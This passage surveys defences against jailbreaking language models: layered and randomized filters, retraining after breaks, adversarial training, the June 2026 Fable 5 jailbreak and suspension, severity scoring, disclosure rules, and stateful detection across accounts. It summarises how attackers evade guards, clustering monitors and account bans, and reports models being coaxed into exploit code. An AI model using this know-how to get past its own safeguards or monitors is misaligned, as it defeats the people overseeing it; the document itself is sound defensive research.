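Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran attacks that adapted to each safeguard and to the full stack. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, reduced that to 3% on its own. All seven together reduced it to 2%, a difference too small to mean anything. Against the other six together, 57% of attacks still succeeded, more than the 47% predicted from testing each one separately.

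The extra layers made the system refuse many more harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adding the guard model alone raised this to 26%, and the full stack raised it to 83%, above the 60% predicted by adding up the refusals from separate tests. An operator would have been much better off with the guard model alone, though its strength depended on the attack. A different kind of search, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time.

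The six weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful goals, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the overlap is probably because some goals are easier than others. Cunningham and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing pairs of filters on the same exchanges.

A system can also choose a filter at random for each request, so that an attacker doesn't know which one to prepare for. The theory comes from image recognition. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that some randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their method kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a standard defence. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reported that such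 gains gave a false sense of security, because the attacks in earlier tests suited single classifiers and worked poorly on random combinations.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Suppose an attacker can fool them on shares η₁ and η₂ of inputs. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Randomizing helps only if P is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best policy is then a coin toss, which lowers the attacker's success rate to

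(η₁ + η₂ − P)/2.

If both classifiers fail on 60% of inputs and P is 20%, the rate falls to 50%. For two equally vulnerable classifiers, the rate can fall by at most half.

This formula covers a single attempt, but a chatbot user can try again. If the system picks one of two filters at random for each request, a request that fools only one of them gets through half the time, and at least one of five tries would succeed 97% of the time. With a fixed filter, resending the same request achieves nothing. Requiring every request to pass both filters would always stop this one, but it would take more computing and produce more false positives. Random choice therefore works poorly against persistent users unless the operator also limits retries.

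### Guards that reason before deciding

Some newer guards write out an analysis before giving a verdict, which might help them recognize a disguised request. *CourtGuard* (2026) has language models debate a request against a written policy. One version scored a perfect F1 of 1.0 on a collection called "Adaptive Attacks", but every guard was tested on the same fixed collection, so the attacks had not adapted to CourtGuard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its knowledge base from feedback. Across more than ten established families of attack, it detected 93.1% of attacks from the request alone and 93.9% when it also checked the answer.

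A guard model's score on established attacks can greatly overstate how well it handles new ones. Young (2025) tested ten public guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of new prompts. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Until someone runs a search adapted to the reasoning guards, it is hard to tell whether their accuracy would fall as much as Qwen3Guard-8B's or as little as Granite Guardian's.

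Reasoning also takes time and money. Sharma and colleagues compared their first fine-tuned filters with a larger model prompted to reason step by step. The filters stopped more attacks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less. That comparison used models from 2024, and newer ones reason much better, but a guard still can't write an analysis after every token without slowing the answer. A reasoning guard is more practical as the second stage of a cascade, which handles only a small share of traffic.

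### Making a filter block harmless content

An attacker can also search for harmless content that a filter will block. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made almost invisible changes to ordinary pictures and tested the altered pictures on four open guard models that check images together with text. The guards had accepted nearly all the original pictures. With the strongest changes, they blocked between 76% and 86% of realistic requests on one set of pictures. The guard that reasons before deciding did only slightly better than the others, blocking 76%.

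An attacker could post such pictures online for other people to upload. Those users would then have innocent requests refused, and might be accused of uploading violent or sexual content, since Shi and colleagues could also make a guard label a harmless picture that way. In a test with weaker changes to the pictures, compressing them first reduced the attack's success rate only from 78% to 71%.

The attack required full access to the guard's parameters, and images made for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. A company with a private filter is therefore much less exposed to this method than one that uses a public guard model. Systems with several filters that block a request whenever any filter flags it are the most exposed, because an attacker only has to trigger the weakest filter.

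## Retraining after each break

After someone gets past a classifier, the operator can retrain it so that the same method stops working. Attackers then look for another method. The operator's protection depends on how long retraining takes and how long attackers take to find a new method.

### How long a break stays open

Suppose attackers need B days after each fix to find a new break, and the operator needs P days to fix it. A full cycle lasts B + P days, and the system is exposed for

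P/(B + P)

of the time. With B = 30 and P = 10, that is 25%. Cutting P to 5 lowers exposure to 14%. Keeping P at 10 and doubling B to 60 would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two matters. These numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real service.

P includes the time before the operator learns of the break. If 8 of the 10 days pass before anyone reports the break and retraining takes the other 2, halving the retraining time lowers exposure only from 25% to 23%, while halving the reporting time lowers it to 17%. An operator that can already retrain quickly may therefore gain more by making breaks easier to report.

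The formula assumes that attackers stop searching while a break is open. If they instead search all the time and find new breaks at random, one every B days on average, several can be open at once. The exposed share is then 1 − e^(−P/B), or 28% and 15% for the two cases above.

Some attackers can still get through when the exposed share is small. In the simple model, an attacker who hears of each break immediately and has no deadline never waits more than 30 days, whether P is 10 or 5. Fast fixes mostly stop people who are in a hurry or who hear of a method only after it has circulated for a while.

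### Learning from a few examples

After a new break, the operator usually has only a few examples to learn from. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes using a language model to write many variations of those examples and training the filter on the enlarged set. This kind of fix works better when the next attack resembles the last one.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained models against Jev, tested a similar idea in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. Their filter, LADE, uses the probabilities that the protected model assigns to 500 possible first tokens of its answer, chosen because their probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests. LADE compares the pattern of probabilities for each new request with the patterns for known harmful ones, and blocks the request if the average distance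 to the five nearest patterns is small enough.

An operator updates LADE by adding the patterns of successful attacks to a second reference set. The filter then blocks anything close to either set. This requires no retraining, so a fix takes little longer than collecting the examples. The table shows the effect of one update.

| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts from the same attack method, caught | 42.0% | 93.5% |
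| Ordinary harmful requests, caught | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Harmless requests, blocked | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Prompts from a renewed search against the filter, caught | 24% | 48% |

The update cut the miss rate from 58% to 6.5% against the known method. In the last row, the attacker knew everything about the filter, including the added examples, and searched again. The update then cut the miss rate only from 76% to 52%. Lee and colleagues conclude that adding examples helps against renewed attacks but doesn't guarantee robustness to unseen ones. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the original filter also missed 52% in a separate adaptive test, without any added examples. Users of a commercial service would know much less about the filter than the attacker in the last row did.

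The update more than doubled the share of harmless requests that LADE blocked. For the example service with a million requests a day, the filter would wrongly block about 32,000 more requests daily. LADE's method can only add to what the filter blocks, so updates can't reduce false positives. If each of ten breaks led to an update that added as many false positives as this one, the filter would end up blocking about a third of harmless requests. Full retraining can also reduce false positives.

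### Training the attacker and the filter together

Before release, a developer can train its own model to attack the filter, retrain the filter on the results, and repeat the process. This way it doesn't have to wait for outsiders to find each break.

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this with a filter that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. When the filter rejects an action, it sends a message that both the agent and the attacker can read. The attacker and the filter took turns revising their own written lists of lessons from past rounds, while the underlying models stayed fixed. The practice rounds used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful goal in the same simulated setting.

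Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the initial filter, 36.5% after the filter's first update and 32.7% after its second. Two further updates brought no improvement, and the average stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new version of the attacker also recovered some of its lost success against the filter it faced.

| Filter | Success of the previous attacker | Success of the next attacker |
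| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After the second update | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After the third update | 37.5% | 39.1% |

One pair of tasks equals about 1.5 percentage points, so the attacker's gains were one pair, three pairs and one pair. All these figures are in-sample, because the researchers measured them on the same 65 pairs they used for training. They show how the contest developed but not how the filter would do on new tasks.

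Man and colleagues froze the filter after its second update and tested it on 474 other scenarios against an attacker that adapted to every message. The best version lowered attack success from 78.4% without a filter to 14.1%, averaged over three agents. Most of that reduction came from having a filter at all. In a comparison on one agent, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time against a filter with no learned lessons and a fixed rejection message, and 22.1% of the time against the fully trained filter. The main benefit of training was that the agent completed 86.1% of legitimate tasks under attack, up from 64.0%, because the trained filter's messages included instructions for continuing safely.

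With a weaker model as the filter, explaining rejections without this training raised attack success from 30.3% to 39.3%, and training brought it back to 31.1%. Much of the fall from 51.0% to 32.7% during training therefore probably came from the filter learning to reveal less. This helps an operator that wants to explain its refusals, but it is weaker evidence that repeated retraining makes a filter steadily harder to beat.

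A filter trained only on the latest attack may also get worse at stopping an older one. Suppose version 1 of a filter stops 90% of type A attacks and 60% of type B, while version 2 stops 60% of type A and 90% of type B. Attackers use type B against version 1 and succeed 40% of the time. When the operator retrains the filter and deploys version 2, the attackers go back to type A and still succeed 40% of the time, even though the operator has fixed every break it saw.

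To avoid this, Man and colleagues kept every earlier attacker and filter. They recorded how often each attacker beat each filter and used those results to calculate the mixture of opponents that would expose the most weaknesses. Training against this mixture gave an attack success rate of 31.1% on the new scenarios, compared with 36.2% when they trained only against the newest opponent and 35.8% when the attacker never improved. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences could partly be due to chance. During training, the second of the four attackers was the most successful against the filter's third update, which suggests that operators should test each new version against old attacks as well.

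Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and the defender at the same time. The defender was the generative model itself, so the results apply only indirectly to filters. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the attacker could win by making the model produce gibberish. The researchers instead rewarded the attacker for getting the model to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, so the model had to learn to avoid both kinds of error.

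In theory this game has a single equilibrium, because the best answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. A real model can't choose its answer to every prompt separately, so training may not reach that equilibrium. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training cut the success rates of two adaptive searches that produce readable text from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a search that produces unreadable strings fell only from 62% to 25%, because the attacker in training had written only readable text.

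Training against an improving attacker instead of a fixed one lowered attack success from 16.6% to 8.5% on one benchmark but only from 5.1% to 4.7% on another. The models also refused more harmless requests that were written to resemble attacks. The share answered fell from 100% to 94% for the Qwen model and from 99% to 70% for a Llama model.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 went through a full break-and-fix cycle in about three weeks. Anthropic released it on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5, for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

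A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, and posted screenshots of material on topics such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the text, and that the rest was general, publicly available information. It also said that the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't switch off the separate filters. The filters do run separately, but that doesn't prove they blocked dangerous content in this case. Anthropic's evidence that they did was its own review of recent usage, which found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce such content.

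Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic said that day, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

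Anthropic then tested whether the finding gave attackers anything new. Weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities described in the report. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the hacking abilities that set the new model apart.

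Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

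The government knew of the report within three days of the release, and the model returned 19 days after the order. If Fable 5 had stayed online unchanged, the reported technique would have worked for at least 19 of the first 22 days, or 86%. The suspension prevented this, but it also blocked every harmless request. A company can seldom suspend a model this way, and one case is weak evidence of how long the next break or the next fix will take.

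### What a 99% block rate shows about variants

Anthropic's figure covers one known technique, which the company had trained the new filter to stop. Even so, someone who tries that technique often enough may still get through. Anthropic says that what the model may reveal in those cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A retrained filter's success rate against the original technique is only weak evidence of how well it stops variants. Suppose an attacker can think of 20 variants, and the filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one variant works is then 88%. If the filter has a 99% chance of stopping each variant, the attacker's chance falls to 18%. Testing the original technique can't distinguish between these two cases, however many times the test is repeated.

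Testing a few variants many times has a similar weakness, because attempts with the same variant tend to have the same outcome. If a tester makes n attempts in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the attempts are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 attempts spread over ten variants, and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 20. If all 1,000 failed, the 3/n rule would allow a true miss rate of up to about 15% across variants, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent failures would suggest.

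In the LADE experiments, the updated filter caught 93.5% of new prompts from the method it had learned from, but 48% when the attacker searched again. The spam filters described earlier recovered almost completely after retraining, but only against word lists they had already seen. Anthropic's filter may generalise better than either because it is a trained language model and the company has far more data, but the published figure doesn't show whether it does.

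A more informative test would keep some variants out of the training data and measure how many of them the new filter blocks. The company could also ask the people who found the break to try again, and report how long they needed. That time would estimate B, which matters as much as P. If a fix takes 5 days and the next break takes 30, the system is exposed 14% of the time. If a simple variant works after 3 days, exposure rises to 63% with the same 5-day fix.

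Anthropic reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the update and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. No numbers accompany that judgement, so readers can't tell from it how much protection the update added.

### The safety margin and the size of a break

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic had given Fable 5's cyber filter a much wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, and a jailbreak may unlock only requests within that margin.

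Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score 80 or more. The operator blocks everything from 60 upwards, leaving a margin of 20 points. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 15 gets a request with a score of 70 past the filter, but a harmful one with a score of 80 drops only to 65 and stays blocked. A jailbreak must lower scores by more than 20 points to get harmful content through. A wider margin gives the operator more warning, because weak jailbreaks show up before strong ones. The drawback is that the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80.

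Anthropic distinguishes three sizes of jailbreak. A minor one reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests, but not the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful one unlocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour and little else. A universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor, and said nobody had yet discovered a universal one. FAR.AI didn't find one in its July test, described earlier, either.

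In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of request that the cyber filter has to tell apart:

- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and developing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
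- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The filter should allow these, although it sometimes blocks them by mistake.

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the low-risk category, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit code is harder to place, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, above the safety margin, and says it blocks automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic's case for calling the break minor therefore depends more on the comparison with weaker models than on the type of request. That comparison is a reasonable test of how much an attacker gained, but it doesn't show whether the same technique could have drawn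 out something that weaker models can't do.

### Scoring severity

Neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak when the Amazon report appeared. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

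- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total points determine a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level but never lower it, for example if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or no fix is possible soon. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

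Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would rate CJS-0 today. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would also rate CJS-0 or close to it if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The government had treated that finding as a reason to restrict the model. A shared scale might have shortened the argument, but both sides would still have had to agree on how much the technique could do.

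A technique's score on the fourth criterion, discoverability, can also change quickly. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero. It gets full points once someone publishes it, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed. An operator that puts off fixing a low-rated jailbreak is therefore relying on nobody else finding or leaking it. The draft also rates what a technique has produced so far, but that technique may become more serious when the company puts a stronger model behind the same filter.

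### Who hears about a break, and who judges it

Companies mostly grade reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. The grading rules are often secret, and a finding that one company considers critical may matter little to another. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself.

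Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many researchers have nowhere to send a finding. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google asks users to flag bad answers inside its products, but users can't describe there the method that produced them. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

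OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. A researcher who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies.

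This can undo much of the benefit of fast retraining. Suppose one company fixes a shared break in 5 days, and a second company also takes 5 days but hears of the break 30 days later. With B = 30, the first company is exposed 14% of the time and the second 54%.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it started after the export controls, has looser rules. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they agree the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it, and think the difference from the weapons programme reflects outside pressure more than the level of risk. Another, less cynical explanation is that security researchers have long experience of publishing software flaws after a fix, and defenders learn from what they publish. The public gains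 much less from details of a technique for obtaining weapons instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it could cause serious harm. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Governments and other companies would receive warnings in the meantime. They also want companies to publish their grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has had a similar role for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

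A clearinghouse would tell companies about breaks sooner and take grading away from the company with the most to lose. It would also have to hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which attackers would want to steal. Each additional company that receives a report before a fix raises the risk of a leak. For a break that affects only one company's filter, direct reporting is probably safer, as long as someone reads the reports.

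By August 3, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had found none when it tested the model in July, but it tried only a fixed pool of known techniques.

### Loosening a filter again

Retraining can also correct a filter that blocks too much. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

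Anthropic's August 7 update cut biology hand-overs by about 85%. To prepare it, the company consulted internal and outside experts and described harmless uses in much more detail in the filter's constitution. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should notice the difference most. The filter still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic plans to give them access through a separate programme for trusted users.

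Anthropic had Fable 5's new cyber filter in place within 19 days of the government's order, and it blocked more harmless work than before. The more precise biology filter arrived 59 days after the release. A company under pressure can close a break quickly by blocking a wide range of similar requests, but working out which of those requests are safe takes longer. If new breaks arrive faster than the company can sort them, false positives will build up, much as they would with repeated updates to LADE.

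Loosening a filter can also let old attacks work again. Anthropic checked that the new biology filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish a miss rate for either version. An attack that failed in June because the filter blocked nearly everything about biology might succeed against the narrower filter. FAR.AI's July result for biology therefore applies to the old filter, and someone would have to repeat the test to see how well the new one resists attacks.

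## Detecting the search across queries and accounts

An operator can retrain a filter only after learning that someone has got past it. The successful request sets off no alarm, but the failed attempts before it usually do. A filter that evaluates each exchange alone doesn't use those failures, so an attacker can fail thousands of times without risk. Stateful detection checks many queries or accounts for signs that someone is searching for a way past the filter.

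### What a ban costs an attacker

Suppose an operator bans an account after m flags, a search produces F flags on average before it succeeds, and a new account costs c. The attacker then needs about F/m accounts, which cost cF/m. The automated search by Davies and colleagues sent about 660,000 queries to one classifier from accounts exempt from bans. If the classifier flagged half of those queries and the operator banned accounts after 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $16,500, or 50 times the $330 spent on queries.

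Bans are much less effective against short searches. Successful searches against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, took a median of 46 queries. With a limit of 100 flags, most of these searches would succeed before the first ban.

Banning users after fewer flags would catch more people searching for a way past the filter, but it would also ban more honest users. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated actions and reviews that start when a user's violations pass set thresholds. If errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month to a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% would have about a 1 in 5,800 chance of reaching five flags in a month, and a 1 in 70 chance of reaching three. A chemist whose work triggers the filter ten times as often would have a 56% chance of being banned each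 month, even if the ban came only at the fifth flag.

The estimate cF/m also assumes that each account belongs to one person who pays for it. A company that resells access may send thousands of customers' requests through a single account, which makes one attacker's flags hard to pick out and means a ban would cut off every customer. With stolen accounts, c is only the price of a stolen login, and the owner gets the bill and the ban. The estimate can also be too low, since an operator that links accounts through a payment card or network address can close many at once, though linking by network address risks banning honest people who share a university network.

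### Image classifiers from 2019 to 2023

Researchers first tested stateful detection on image classifiers. Attackers alter a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it, which means sending long runs of nearly identical pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. Their detector compares each new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account, and the operator cancels the account if the average distance is too small. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. Since the operator cancels an account after one detection, m is 1 and the number of detections equals the number of accounts an attacker needs.

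Four years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested the same detector in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). They are a different team from the Feng and colleagues who forecast attack success rates.

| Attack on the 2019 detector | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient estimation, 2019 | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
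| Boundary following, 2019 | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation adapted to the detector, 2019 | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Slowest attack in the 2023 test | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |
| Fastest attack in the 2023 test | 98% | 67 | 2 |

The number of accounts fell mainly because the newer attacks needed far fewer queries, and the detector can't react until an account has sent about 50. The comparison makes the detector look slightly worse than it should, because some of the 2023 attacks received scores instead of only labels, and some could succeed by causing any mistake rather than a particular one.

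Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection. If the detector kept pictures for 100 hours, spreading out an attack that would otherwise be detected 97 times would take more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 pictures, one successful attack would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector. Storage would cost the operator at most 14 cents per user a month.

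Later designs kept one record of queries from all accounts and rejected similar pictures instead of banning anyone, so extra accounts didn't help attackers. One design, Blacklight, stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried. But attackers could learn something from each rejection about what the defence counted as similar. For every combination of defence and dataset, the best attack using this information succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per successful attack. Making Blacklight count more pictures as similar raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

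*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how much a stateful defence can detect at a given false positive rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the 2023 attack gets past a newer detector only by adding so much noise that the altered image no longer serves its purpose.

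### Grouping conversations

Stateful detection is harder for language models than for image classifiers because many honest users ask a chatbot almost the same question, while few send thousands of nearly identical pictures. Attackers can also reword a request freely, so a detector has to compare what requests mean, not just their wording.

Some misuse is visible only when many conversations are viewed together. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The company's Clio tool picks out features of each conversation to find patterns across users (Axios, *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse*, 2024). Clio exposed a network of accounts generating text to manipulate search rankings, according to a report in the newsletter Platformer quoted in *Clio* (onut, 2024).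 The spammers had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to escape the normal filters.

Clio looks for patterns in past conversations. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for live traffic. It groups similar sessions from different accounts, and when a group contains enough moderately suspicious sessions, a language model reads them together. They tested it on hacking tasks split across accounts so that each session looked like ordinary engineering. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. The new monitor caught them about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic.

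Brown and colleagues mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and found that the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large. The advantage might be much smaller on a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack. During two months of testing by people with full access to the monitor, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them across accounts.

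In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested the same design against automated jailbreak searches. Once a group contained five similar queries, a language model classified the group from a sample of them. If it classified the group as harmful, the defence blocked every later query that joined. This cut one search's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%. It also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%, which would be about 35,000 a day on the service with a million requests.

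A defence that looks for searches across queries and accounts has to group an attacker's queries together, recognise the group as an attack and spare harmless users. Sabolić and colleagues found attacks on each of these steps. Searches adapted to avoid grouping succeeded 97% and 100% of the time, and searches aimed at the model that classifies the groups always succeeded. A third attack raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, 0.1% of the traffic. Attackers who had to guess how the defence measured similarity still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

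An operator with account records might do better than the defence in this experiment, which had no account information and so could not ban anyone. The adapted searches still had to get past a filter that judged each query alone, and one of them had a budget of up to 250,000 queries per request. An operator could have counted every query that this filter blocked towards a ban.

Whether bans help depends on whether the operator can tell which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks that an attacker splits into pieces honest users also request. A new account is a useful warning sign when attackers always use new accounts and honest users return to familiar ones, but if honest users also arrive under new accounts, the monitor has to treat both groups alike.

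Suppose the classifier is allowed to block 1% of such honest requests, and a task has four pieces, about the average in the study. It would then block 1% of the attacker's pieces too, so all four would get through 96% of the time. An attacker who can resend a blocked piece from another account would almost always succeed.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. The result depends on their assumption that new identities are easy to get and impossible to link. One possible remedy they list is adding a cost to new identities.

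### Asking the model afterwards

Anthropic also collects flags without telling the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-assessment. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

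A model can recognise harmful requests that it didn't refuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7, an older model, answered up to 30% of the requests it correctly identified as harmful.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can itself be wrong. If that classifier found 80% of harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of harmful conversations, depending on how many it caught that the stronger classifier missed. Some of self-assessment's apparent false positives might also be real misuse.

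A classifier with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 out of a million harmless conversations a day. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. According to the report, this process exposed one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse and, in September, a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

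Self-assessment did much worse as a live filter, cutting attack success only from 79% to 54%. ifeng.com (凤凰网) attributes this to the feedback that a visible block gives an attacker. A silent flag gives no such feedback, but it doesn't stop the harmful answer from going out. Silent flags are therefore better suited to misuse that continues for days than to a single answer about a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic described using live filters for the most dangerous requests alongside more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks.

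An immediate ban also shows the attacker which query triggered detection. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggested delaying each cancellation until the account reaches the next of several preset query counts. One such schedule would have given attackers at most 10% more queries per account.

### A second filter as a canary

A second classifier may catch an attack that the main one misses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a "canary", a second classifier that scores the same input. A large difference between the two scores raises an alarm.

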